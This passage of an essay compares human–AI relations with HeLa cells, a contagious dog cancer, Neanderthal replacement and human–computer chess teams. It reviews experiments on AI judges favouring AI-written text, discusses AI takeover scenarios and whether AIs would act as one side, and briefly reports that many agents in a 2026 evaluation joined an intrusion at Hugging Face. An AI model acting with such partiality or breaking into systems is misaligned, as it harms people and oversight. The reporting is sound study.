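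HeLa cells are human by ancestry but look odd under a microscope. A healthy human cell has 46 chromosomes, the packages that hold its DNA. *The Genomic and Transcriptomic Landscape of a HeLa Cell Line* (Landry, Pyl and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis of one HeLa line whose cells had 76 to 80, including 22 to 25 abnormal ones. In the line sequenced for the paper, some of the damage looks as though chromosomes had shattered and rejoined in the wrong order. Even the cells' ancestry is not entirely human, because they also contain DNA from the papillomavirus that caused Lacks's cancer.

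They are also very good at displacing other cells. A single HeLa cell that fell into a dish would outgrow everything else there within a month, according to Discover's *No Longer Human*, an article about whether the cells are a new species. Some scientists who thought they were studying liver cells were studying Lacks's cervical cancer. *Henrietta Lacks, HeLa cells, and cell culture contamination* (2009) describes the growing evidence of such mix-ups by the 1970s. Some cultures that supposedly came from breast cancers or from mice turned out to be HeLa. HeLa has contaminated an estimated 10% to 20% of cell lines.

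In 1991 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen and his colleague Virginia Maiorana proposed that HeLa cells were a new species of microbe, which they named *Helacyton gartleri* after Stanley Gartler, the geneticist who first documented the cells' success. Van Valen argued that HeLa cells have no connection to people's bodies, live in a completely different niche, do not mate with humans and evolve separately. The marine biologist Richard Strathmann made a similar case in the same issue of *Evolutionary Theory*, a journal Van Valen edited.

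Van Valen and Strathmann disagreed about how to classify the new species. Strathmann thought that HeLa and many other cancer lines had turned from animals into protists, a broad group that then included all kinds of single-celled organisms. Van Valen refused to call them protists, because that would mean the same group had evolved twice, billions of years apart. But he had no better place to put them, since cells that die outside their culture medium don't fit well among the primates either.

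Most biologists never accepted the new species. Some objected that HeLa's survival is artificial and that we can learn little about evolution in nature from evolution in a dish, and other journals had rejected Strathmann's paper for this reason. This objection is weak. As Van Valen pointed out, modern corn is a product of selective breeding and cannot survive without farmers either, but nobody doubts that corn is a species.

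A better objection is that HeLa is too unstable and varied to be one species. *High variability of genomic instability and gene expression profiling* compared four batches of HeLa cells. One had mostly 60 to 66 chromosomes per cell, and another had 71 to 79. When the researchers grew new cultures from single cells of a third batch, each culture again contained some cells with 49 to 81 chromosomes and others with 92 to 240. A biologist describing *Helacyton gartleri* would struggle to say which of these cells was typical. The name is now mainly a curiosity, and Cellosaurus, a database of cell lines, lists it as a synonym for HeLa.

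Discover's *Are Cancers Actually New Species of Life?*, which discusses a later proposal to treat cancers in general as species, calls the idea "philosophical wordplay" because it would not help anyone cure a cancer. That is fair as far as medicine goes, but the label could matter to the Lacks family. Since 2013, researchers who want to see the HeLa genome have had to apply to a committee that includes two of Henrietta Lacks's relatives, and this arrangement makes sense only if the cells are still in some way hers.

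HeLa shows that a lineage can come to compete with different rivals without becoming less aggressive. The cancer arose from Lacks's own cells, competed with the rest of her body for resources, and killed her. Its descendants now compete with other cell cultures for space and nutrients in laboratory dishes. They don't deprive people of food, and Jonas Salk used them to test the first polio vaccine. By Roden's standard, they also haven't disconnected from the human world, since they would die if laboratories stopped feeding them.

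### A contagious cancer of dogs

Canine transmissible venereal tumour is a cancer that has always lived on dogs, the species it came from. It usually causes tumours on the genitals and spreads during mating, when living cancer cells rub off one dog and settle on another. *Clonal origin and evolution of a transmissible cancer* (Murgia, Pritchard and colleagues, 2006) compared tumours with blood from the dogs that carried them and showed that the cancer cells themselves are passed on. Each tumour was genetically different from the dog carrying it, but tumours from 40 dogs on five continents all belonged to one line of cells, which came from a single animal that died long ago.

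Estimates of when that animal lived vary widely. Murgia and colleagues put the origin between 200 and 2,500 years ago, while a 2009 analysis by Rebbeck and colleagues put it more than 6,000 years ago. Strakova and Murchison (2015), in *The cancer which survived*, gave about 11,000 years, using a type of mutation that builds up at a steady rate. The largest of these studies compared 546 tumours and lowered the estimate to between 4,000 and 8,500 years, according to the University of Cambridge's *The curious tale of the cancer ‘parasite’ that sailed the seas*. It also found that all living tumours share an ancestor from only about 1,900 years ago. This may explain some of the disagreement, because differences among living tumours directly indicate only when their latest common ancestor lived, and the date of the original dog has to be inferred from them less directly.

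The cancer reached the Americas about 500 years ago, on ships carrying European settlers and their dogs, and nearly all tumours there today descend from that one introduction. It then spread to Africa and back to India, mostly through European colonies. Strakova and Murchison report that it is established in at least 90 countries.

To live in a new dog, the cancer has to survive an immune system that would normally destroy tissue from another animal. Cells carry surface molecules that identify which body they belong to. The tumour cells have largely stopped displaying theirs, so the new dog's immune system has less to recognise. Some immune cells attack cells that lack these molecules, and it is still unclear how the tumour escapes them.

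It is a fairly mild parasite. It spreads through mating, so it benefits when its hosts are well enough to mate. According to *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours*, a tumour typically grows for a time, then stops growing or shrinks, and it seldom kills dogs other than puppies and those with weak immune systems. Strakova and Murchison speculate that it may also prompt its host to make extra red blood cells, which would make up for bleeding from the tumour.

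The cancer has also taken DNA from its hosts. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have their own DNA, which gradually accumulates harmful mutations in an old line of cells. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* found that the tumours had replaced theirs with mitochondrial DNA from host dogs at least five times. Taking ordinary chromosomal DNA seems to be much rarer. In *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer*, Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2025) searched 174 tumour genomes from dogs and Tasmanian devils, which have two contagious cancers of their own, and found one instance. About 2,000 years ago, a dog tumour took up a fragment of a dog's DNA containing 133 complete genes. Its descendants in Nepal and India still carry the fragment, apparently without benefit.

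Such borrowing may not be enough to save the tumour. The Cambridge researchers found no sign that natural selection was removing harmful mutations from the rest of its DNA, so it should slowly deteriorate. They thought it would take tens of thousands of years to disappear, but people can remove it faster. It responds well to the chemotherapy drug vincristine, and according to *Canine Transmissible Venereal Tumor*, a study of cases in Brazil, locally acquired cases have almost vanished from Western European countries that strictly control their dog populations.

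Biologists have been much more willing to treat contagious cancers as species than they were with HeLa. *Group phenotypic composition in cancer* lists nine in the wild, including six in shellfish, and reports that researchers currently view them as new parasitic species. Yet anyone who classifies strictly by descent would have to call the contagious tumour found in dogs a dog. The animal in which it began was more closely related to modern dogs than to modern wolves, and that animal's cancer cells have been dividing ever since. If a dog and its tumour are both dogs, then being of the same kind does not prevent one from living as a parasite on the other.

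It is unclear whether Hanson's readers should count this tumour as a good heir. It meets several of his conditions, since it inherited nearly all its founder's genes, needs support and has spread around the world. But it fails his condition about not harming the other descendants. The tumour depends on dogs, so it would die out if it exterminated them. In Lo and Zhao's model, the same kind of dependence protects people when AI lineages rely wholly on humans for repair.

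### Why similarity can make competition worse

Darwin thought that closely related species, like members of the same species, become rivals because they have similar needs. In *The Origin of Species* he wrote that, when species compete, "the struggle will generally be more severe between species of the same genus" than between species of different genera. His examples include a swallow that had spread in parts of the United States as another swallow declined, and a small Asian cockroach that had driven out a larger relative in Russia. He admitted that probably nobody could say precisely why one species had beaten another.

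Experiments partly support him. Violle, Nemergut and colleagues (2011), in *Phylogenetic limiting similarity and competitive exclusion*, put pairs of single-celled predator species in jars and found that one species eliminated the other more often and sooner when the two were closely related. Cahill, Kembel and colleagues (2008), in *Does phylogenetic relatedness influence the strength of competition among vascular plants?*, found little such effect in plants. Most plants need light, water and the same few minerals, however distantly related they are, so kinship may be a poor guide to how much their needs overlap.

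The standard way to describe this overlap is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and 1930s:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) / K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and t is time, so the left-hand sides are the rates at which the populations grow or shrink. The constants r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates of each population when it is small and has no competitors. The carrying capacities, K₁ and K₂, are the numbers of individuals that the environment could support if the other population were absent. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one member of population 2 holds back population 1, compared with one extra member of population 1. The coefficient α₂₁ measures the reverse effect. A coefficient of 0 means that the other population has no effect, and a coefficient of 1 means that each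 of its members holds a population back as much as one extra member of that population would.

Suppose the first population has a carrying capacity of 100, the second has 90, and both coefficients are 1, meaning their needs overlap completely. The first population grows whenever the combined total is below 100, but the second grows only when the total is below 90. At a total of 95, the first is still growing while the second is shrinking. This continues until the first reaches 100 and the second dies out. A slightly higher carrying capacity is therefore enough for the first population to replace the second, even if the first starts with a single breeding pair and never attacks anyone.

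If both coefficients are 0.5 instead, each population limits its own growth more than the other's. The populations stop changing when N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 90, which gives about 73 for the first and 53 for the second. Both persist, and their total of roughly 127 is higher than either could reach alone because together they use resources that one would have left.

If the first population has filled its territory with 100 members when a few members of the second arrive, the newcomers face a burden of 100 times the coefficient. They can increase only if this burden is less than their own capacity of 90, so in this example the coefficient must be below 0.9. The second population could therefore survive either by becoming better at using the shared resource or by becoming more different from the first. Above about 1.11, where each population hinders the other more than it hinders itself,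 the outcome depends on which has the larger head start.

HeLa in a contaminated dish is close to the first case, since it uses much the same nutrients as the human cells around it and grows faster and denser. The dog cancer doesn't fit these equations at all, because more dogs help the tumour rather than compete with it. Ecologists use other equations for parasites. The competition model is thus least useful for the closest relatives in the example, and whether two kinds compete depends on how each gets its living.

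### Neanderthals and modern humans

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after modern humans spread into their territory from Africa. The two groups hunted similar animals and used similar stone tools, so their needs must have overlapped a great deal. They also had children together.

Geneticists can date this interbreeding from the length of the Neanderthal stretches in people's DNA. A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human inherits whole Neanderthal chromosomes, but chromosomes exchange pieces in each later generation, so the Neanderthal stretches become shorter over time. Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues examined more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes in *Neandertal ancestry through time* (2024) and concluded that nearly all the Neanderthal DNA in living people came from one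 extended period, between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024), dated the interbreeding to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago, using remains from Germany and the Czech Republic of people who lived soon after it.

Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have about 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA, while people of mainly African ancestry usually have much less. Genes also passed the other way in earlier encounters. Li, Comi and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans over the past 200,000 years* that 2.5% to 3.7% of the Neanderthal genome came from modern humans. After accounting for this, they lowered their estimate of the Neanderthal breeding population from about 3,400 to 2,400.

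Models of why the Neanderthals disappeared reach different conclusions largely because they start from different assumptions. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, extended the Lotka-Volterra equations by giving each population a level of culture. Larger populations can sustain more culture, and more culture raises the number of people the land can support, so each gain in numbers makes the next easier. Mainly because of this feedback, they found, a small group of modern humans that arrived with a large enough cultural lead could displace a larger Neanderthal population, even if the two were equally intelligent.

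*Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) simulated Neanderthals and modern humans moving across a map as the climate and vegetation changed. The simulation varied the strength of food competition, interbreeding and sudden cold periods. It reproduced the Neanderthals' disappearance realistically only if modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate change and interbreeding made much less difference.

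Kolodny and Feldman's *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift* (2017) shows that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any advantage. In its model, both live in small bands and are equally capable. Bands sometimes die out by chance, and another band of either kind takes over the land. The only difference is that modern humans keep arriving from Africa. New arrivals can therefore restore the modern human population after any run of bad luck, while a long enough run wipes out the Neanderthals permanently. Under a wide range of assumptions, replacement happens quickly enough to match the archaeological record.

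The equations describe such a case without chance. If both populations have a capacity of 100 and both coefficients are 1, any mixture that adds up to 100 stays as it is. Neither has an advantage, so only chance and new arrivals can change the proportions.

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) went further in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* by leaving modern humans out of their model. They simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest populations. But small populations also have trouble finding mates (an Allee effect) and suffer more from random swings in births and deaths. With all of these factors included, populations of every simulated size could die out. This shows that Neanderthals were in danger before competition with modern humans began,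 but it doesn't rule out that competition took place.

In models of absorption, Neanderthals disappeared through interbreeding, without losing a competition with modern humans. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution by recurrent small-scale immigrations of modern humans*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) assume that small groups of modern humans repeatedly joined the Neanderthals and had children with them, and that neither side had an advantage. They calculate that this would replace almost all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years. In this model, Neanderthal families kept having children, but their descendants gradually ceased to be Neanderthals.

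Some genetic evidence suggests that absorption is not the whole explanation. Hajdinjak, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing the genetic history of late Neanderthals*, sequenced five of the last Neanderthals and found no recent modern human ancestry in any of them, though gradual absorption should have left some. However, five people are a small sample, and the result could also arise if most children of mixed parentage grew up among modern humans. The safest explanation seems to be the one that needs the fewest assumptions, which is that a very small Neanderthal population faced a steady stream of newcomers. Researchers still dispute how much better the newcomers were at finding food.

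Interbreeding is a problem for any model that counts two populations. The Lotka-Volterra equations require every person to belong to N₁ or N₂ and every birth to add to the parents' population, so they have no place for a child with one parent from each. If a researcher counts that child as a modern human, N₂ is lower when a Neanderthal woman has a baby with a modern human than when she has one with another Neanderthal, even though she has just as many descendants. A decline in N₂ could therefore reflect either competition or interbreeding.

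If we count genes rather than people, the Neanderthals are more successful now than ever. Several billion people have 1% or 2% Neanderthal DNA, and together they carry far more of it than the few thousand or tens of thousands of Neanderthals ever did. That would probably have been little consolation to a Neanderthal whose band was starving, and it would be a strange reason for people to welcome a similar future. Still, it matters whether "replaced" means that a group's members died childless or that their grandchildren joined another group.

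### Where AI differs from cells and people

These cases show that relatives can have almost any relationship, from parasitism to interbreeding, but we can't infer from them which one humans and AI will have. Simply substituting humans for N₁ and AI models for N₂ in the equations would be misleading.

Cells divide because of their own chemistry, and people have children for their own reasons, but a company copies an AI model when it expects customers to pay for the copy, and shuts the copy down when they stop paying. The growth rate in the equations would therefore depend as much on the company's budget as on the model. The copies can also be exact, and a company can store a retired model and restart it years later, which is impossible with a Neanderthal. The comparison with cells would be much closer if AI systems began to copy themselves without anyone's approval.

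Carrying capacity is also less fixed than in the worked example, where it stays at 100. People can build more data centres and power stations, and AI may help them produce more food and energy for themselves. If each side raises the other's carrying capacity, the coefficients become negative and the model describes mutual benefit. It would describe competition again if both then ran into the same limit, such as land or electricity.

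AI also descends from humans in a different way. Biological relatives usually inherit needs along with abilities, which is why Darwin could treat kinship as a sign of competition. A language model has learnt to write like a person without coming to need food, sleep or somewhere to raise children. Its overlap with humans is close to zero for food and may be close to complete for routine translation work. Similarity to people increases competition mainly where people are paid for skills the model has learnt from them. Even there, a translator who loses work to a machine can look for another job, whereas competitors in the equations can lose only by dying.

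Darwin's reasoning applies more directly to the rivalry between AI lineages that Lo and Zhao analyse, because chatbots with similar abilities need the same chips and customers. AI models also have a more tangled family tree than most animals. When a developer trains a model on a competitor's output, the model picks up features from a lineage it did not otherwise descend from, much as the dog tumour took mitochondria from its hosts.

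Neanderthals partly survived by having children with modern humans, which no AI model can do. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has a theory of how a lineage's products can become part of it, which would be a kind of absorption without interbreeding.

The neutral model of Neanderthal replacement may carry over best to AI, since it doesn't depend on how anyone reproduces. If a firm filled each vacancy at random with a person or a program, and never gave a program's job back to a person, programs would eventually hold every job, even if they were no better at the work. Real firms don't hire at random, and they can give jobs back to people, so the process would stop once enough of them did.

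## Experiments on whether AI models favour other AI models

Left-handed people compete with right-handed people for jobs, but the two groups aren't rivals, because hardly anyone hires or helps people for being left-handed. Humans and AI could be similar. They would compete as kinds only if being human or AI affected who preferred or helped whom. Researchers can now test whether it does, because people already use language models to recommend products, mark essays and screen job applications.

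### The 2025 study of AI–AI bias

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, adapted a method that economists use to detect discrimination by employers. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent Swedish employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. Laurito and colleagues varied the prose instead of the name. They collected 109 product listings from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers with their abstracts, and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) wrote their own versions of these texts, then chose between the human version and an AI version.

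Suppose one of the products is a desk lamp. GPT-4 reduces the seller's listing to a list of facts, such as the lamp's height and bulb type, without the seller's phrasing. A model then writes an advertisement from the lamp's title and this list, without seeing the original. Another model, or the same one, reads both texts and has to recommend one lamp to a client. An earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), gives the wording of the request, which requires a choice "even if the product being described is more or less functionally identical". Both texts describe the same lamp, so a careful shopper would have little reason to prefer either.

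The model then chooses again with the texts in the opposite order, because many models tend to pick whichever text they read first. This habit can hide a preference. A model that always picked the first text would choose the AI version exactly half the time and seem impartial. In the researchers' example, a model picks the first text in 80% of cases and chooses AI prose in 90% of the rest. Overall, it chooses AI prose 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, so its strong preference looks weak.

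Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of text, made the same choices without knowing who had written what, though they could also say that they had no preference. This is how often people and models chose the item with the AI-written text:

| Items | AI author | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
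| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The researchers reasoned that if AI prose contained real evidence of a better product, people would respond to it too. They therefore counted as bias only the gap between how often models and people preferred the AI-written text. That gap is very large for products, moderate for papers and absent for films that GPT-3.5 described.

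The human test included only six people, and the researchers call it preliminary. Models may also notice signs of quality that people miss, although this is hard to believe when both texts describe the same lamp. Or the models may have reacted against something in the human texts, such as signs of the writer's class or nationality. The results would then reflect familiar human prejudices rather than a new prejudice against humans in general.

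The effect may also be smaller when AI shoppers have more options. MediaCat UK's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds* describes a simulated marketplace in which GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose among eight products. Replacing a human description with an AI one raised a product's market share by 2.69% on average, but usually made little difference.

### A shared taste in prose

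The five models in Laurito and colleagues' study judged their own texts as well as each other's, so the data can also show whether each model favoured itself. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found almost no sign of this. After allowing for how appealing each author's texts were and how much each judge liked AI prose in general, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (margin of error −0.8 to 4.6). The data would very probably have revealed a preference of 5 points. The models shared a much stronger preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, which every one of them chose at least 77% of the time.

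Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and tells readers to bear this in mind, but the calculations use the original study's public data. They cover models released by 2024, and newer work on self-preference gives mixed results. In one study from Żatuchin's survey of that work, Yang and colleagues tested 20 AI judges and found that eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down. Other studies in the survey found that models favoured other models from the same developer by roughly 3 to 12 points. That would be partiality towards a lineage, which is much narrower than partiality towards AI in general.

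Academic peer review allows a test outside the laboratory, since both authors and reviewers now use AI. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine learning conferences. At one conference, reviewers who used AI scored human-written papers about 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers about 0.63 points higher. The extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers disappeared when the researchers accounted for paper quality. AI-assisted papers were weaker on average, and reviewers who used AI were lenient towards weak papers whether or not AI had helped write them.

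*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers in a simulation gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched papers by people. When human annotators compared the 15 pairs in which AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI paper, they preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the AI paper in 10. AI reviewers can evidently overrate AI writing, but these pairs were chosen for being extreme, so they can't show how often this happens.

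### Changing the label and keeping the text

In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) found that models liked a text much less when told that an AI had written it. If models sided with AI because it was AI, this should have made them like the text more. The study used *Exercises in Style*, in which Raymond Queneau tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote rival versions of 30 of these, and 556 people and 13 models judged which version suited each style better.

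Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. With correct labels this fell to 29.8%, and when the researchers swapped the labels it rose to 64.1%. People leaned the same way, but less strongly, with rates of 55.3%, 47.8% and 61.5%. One exercise was to tell the story without the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt contained nine. Models chose this failed attempt 29% of the time when it was labelled as AI-written and 64% when it was labelled as human-written. People were less likely to choose it under a human label, perhaps because they had checked for the letter.

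Labels also affect how a model judges work it believes is its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so that there was no prose style for the judges to recognise. When the models judged these selections without labels, their apparent preference for their own disappeared after the researchers allowed for quality, for how strict each judge was, and for two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. But selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 4.9 out of 7, and those labelled as another language model's scored about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. The models marked other AIs down, so this bias isn't solidarity among AIs, though it might be vanity.

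Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested more recent models by changing only the name of a file. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon marked four texts, all written by Popov, under filenames such as "Document_from_Claude". On average, Gemini gave texts with its own name 0.05 points out of 10 more than texts with a rival's name, and the other two models gave theirs slightly less. The effect varied widely between texts. Claude, for example, gave an exam answer 0.75 points more under its own name than under a rival's, but gave part of a book 0.56 points less. Popov did find some self-preference in a second experiment, in which AI models had written the texts.

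### Style, quality or loyalty

There are three main explanations for a model's preference for AI text, and they lead to different predictions:

- **Familiar style.** Models learn by predicting text, and they may like prose that they find easy to predict. In Żatuchin's survey, Wataoka and colleagues found that AI judges give predictable text higher scores whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues found that rewriting two answers in a common style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.
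- **Quality.** An AI advertisement may simply be clearer. On tasks with checkable answers, a strong model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is right.
- **Loyalty.** A model may favour an AI because it is an AI, even when the style is unfamiliar and the AI has nothing better to offer.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying one thing at a time. Researchers could use pairs of lamps that a testing laboratory had ranked. A person and a model would each describe every lamp, and an editor would rewrite each description in the other's style. AI shoppers would then choose between the lamps, sometimes with no label, sometimes with the true author's name and sometimes with a false one. If style matters most, their choices will depend on the phrasing. If they are judging quality, they will choose the better lamp whoever described it. If they favour AI authors as such,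 they will choose the lamp whose description is labelled as a model's, even when the label is false.

However, a label can also be evidence. A model might trust an AI's description because it expects AIs to get the facts right. A test of loyalty therefore needs a stage in which the model has nothing to judge, such as dividing points between strangers. It also needs to distinguish between the model itself, other AIs and people. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) has models play a game about contributing to a common pot, and tells them that they are playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. This can show whether a model favours itself, but not whether it favours AIs over people, because there is no human player.

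*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the right test. The researchers put 64 AI agents into two groups and had each agent divide points between two recipients, where more for one always meant less for the other. The grouping was meaningless, but agents still favoured their own group when everyone involved was an AI. When the researchers said the other group consisted entirely of humans, the favouritism vanished. They suspect the models have learnt a norm of fairness towards people, which can apply only if a model believes it is dealing with people.

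The favouritism between groups of agents probably comes from human writing. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 language models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models not yet trained to follow instructions favoured "us" over "them". A model could learn this pattern from text written by people who favour their own group, such as football fans and patriots, without regarding itself as a member of any group.

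People also favoured partners labelled human in the game described in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026). Players labelled human offered about 3.3 points to partners labelled human and 2.4 to partners labelled AI. Players labelled AI made nearly the same distinction, offering 3.2 and 2.6.

So style and quality seem to explain much more of the evidence than loyalty does. Style alone could still separate humans and AIs. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that people develop a shared shorthand with other people, and models with other models, but that people and models do not develop one together. Telling the AI partner to be brief and use analogies made its exchanges with people about as short as those between people, though people still rated human partners higher. AIs might therefore end up dealing mostly with each other because it is easier.

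The lamp seller loses the sale under either explanation, but her options depend on which one is right. If AI shoppers prefer a certain style, she can ask a chatbot to rewrite her listing, and sellers who can't or won't use one are at a disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of this help a "gate tax". If the shoppers favoured AI sellers themselves, rewriting the listing wouldn't help. It also wouldn't help if the best models worked only for AI businesses, which is the researchers' more speculative worry.

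### Whether AIs would form one side

Replies to Carlsmith's essay on "othering" raised the separate question of whether AIs that were dangerous to people would also act together. If AIs have as little common cause with one another as clever people do, future struggles for power will have people and AIs on both sides. That would undermine many stories of AI takeover, which treat all AIs as a single agent.

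Wang and colleagues' experiment gives this argument some support, because a meaningless grouping was enough to make AI agents discriminate against other AIs. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, suggests that rivalry might even protect people, because one powerful AI might stop another from exterminating humanity if doing so would make the other stronger. This protection would be weak, since it would last only while people's survival suited one of the competitors.

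The comparison with clever people also has a weakness, because clever people grow up in different families and read different books, whereas developers train many models on much the same writing. Models can therefore behave alike without any agreement between them. When GPT-4 wrote the competing description, the five models in the 2025 study chose the human seller's product only 11% of the time. If one AI shopper rejects a seller, the others probably will too, so trying another shopper helps the seller less than it would among human shoppers.

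Shared training text could also change how much models trust others. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on favourable or unfavourable descriptions of people who use AI, then had them play a game in which they could send money to a partner, who could return some of it. Even after ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, models trained on the unfavourable descriptions sent $7.30 to people in general but only $3.70 to users of AI assistants. Those trained on the favourable descriptions sent about $8.60 to each. If a story about AI users, or about AIs themselves, became common online, it might shift many companies' models in the same direction.

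Models trained in similar ways can still behave differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models had become similar in how they competed but differed in how they cooperated. The differences in cooperation make a general alliance of AIs less likely, because an alliance needs members that cooperate on similar terms. But the similarity in competition suggests that many models might identify the same opportunity to gain at someone else's expense.

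Correlation should be strongest among copies of one model. Wu summarises Bostrom's argument that a single AI system has no loyalty problem because its parts all share its goal, whereas employees have their own interests. Copies that work for different customers are not quite parts of one system, since a landlord and a tenant could use the same model to negotiate against each other. But the copies would still share any flaws left by training. More than half of the agents in OpenAI's 2026 evaluation took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, too many to be isolated cases. The rest did not, so even agents from one company in one evaluation did not all act as one side.

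## Chess teams of humans and computers

People can also team up with AIs, as chess players have done for almost thirty years. Because every game has a result, chess provides the clearest record of what a human can add to a machine, and for how long.

### From Deep Blue to freestyle chess

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion that year, played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and beat them all. In 1996 he narrowly won a match against Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. IBM then doubled Deep Blue's processing power, and in 1997 Kasparov lost the rematch 3½–2½. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), he was the first reigning world champion to lose a match to a computer.

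Kasparov next proposed playing with computers instead of against them. In León, Spain, in 1998, he and Veselin Topalov each had a PC to consult during their games, a format he called "advanced chess". They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In the New York Review of Books in 2010, Kasparov wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games prove little, but they suggest that the same tool can make two people both stronger and more equal.

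In 2005 the Playchess server opened the format to everyone with "freestyle" tournaments, which admitted any combination of people and computers, including a computer on its own. The international federation, FIDE (2026), now uses "Freestyle Chess" for a different game with shuffled starting positions. Players called a mixed team a centaur. Shortly before the first tournament ended, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the most powerful player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the final 2½–1½ against a grandmaster who had computers and a strong colleague to help him. Some of the pair's opponents had ratings 1,000 points higher than theirs, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

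Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method for using machines could beat a strong player with a worse method. That is a lot to infer from one tournament, and the results of later ones were less clear. A team that relied on the supercomputer Hydra won the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). In 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone came first in a qualifying event. But Nickel reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) that it came only sixth in the final, which the programmer Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an expert on the French Defence.

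*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a stronger program from 2013 to judge the moves in these tournaments. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the program's choices. But when the paper ranked performances by the size of their mistakes, the teams did very slightly worse than computers playing alone.

In 2014 centaurs still seemed to have an advantage. After 18 of the 29 rounds of a 30-player tournament, they led engines (chess programs) playing alone by 53½ to 42½, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws (Nickel, 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*). Two equally strong sides would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. The centaurs also happened to have the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games.

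By 2017 human-computer teams had almost lost any advantage over engines alone. Ozymandias, in *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum thread about that year's big tournament, called the gap between the leading centaurs and the best engines "negligible". In the same thread Patrik Schoupal, who had come third in a freestyle tournament ten years earlier, wrote that engines could now draw games by themselves and that the joy had gone out of playing. But another player thought he could still spot when the engine Stockfish had misjudged a position and an attack would work.

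No human could now expect to win a match against a leading engine. *AI in Chess* (2026), an online compilation, puts Stockfish above 3,700 on the Elo rating scale, about 820 points ahead of humans. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game. For a gap of 820, that is slightly less than one point in a hundred games. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

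### What the human did

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). It went roughly like this:

1. Before a game, they prepared openings with their opponent in mind.
2. At each important point in the game, they picked a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from experience or because their engines agreed on them.
3. They divided the candidates between them and explored each one in depth.
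4. They compared the verdicts of different engines, mainly Shredder and Fritz, knowing what sorts of position each tended to misjudge.
5. They made the final choice themselves.

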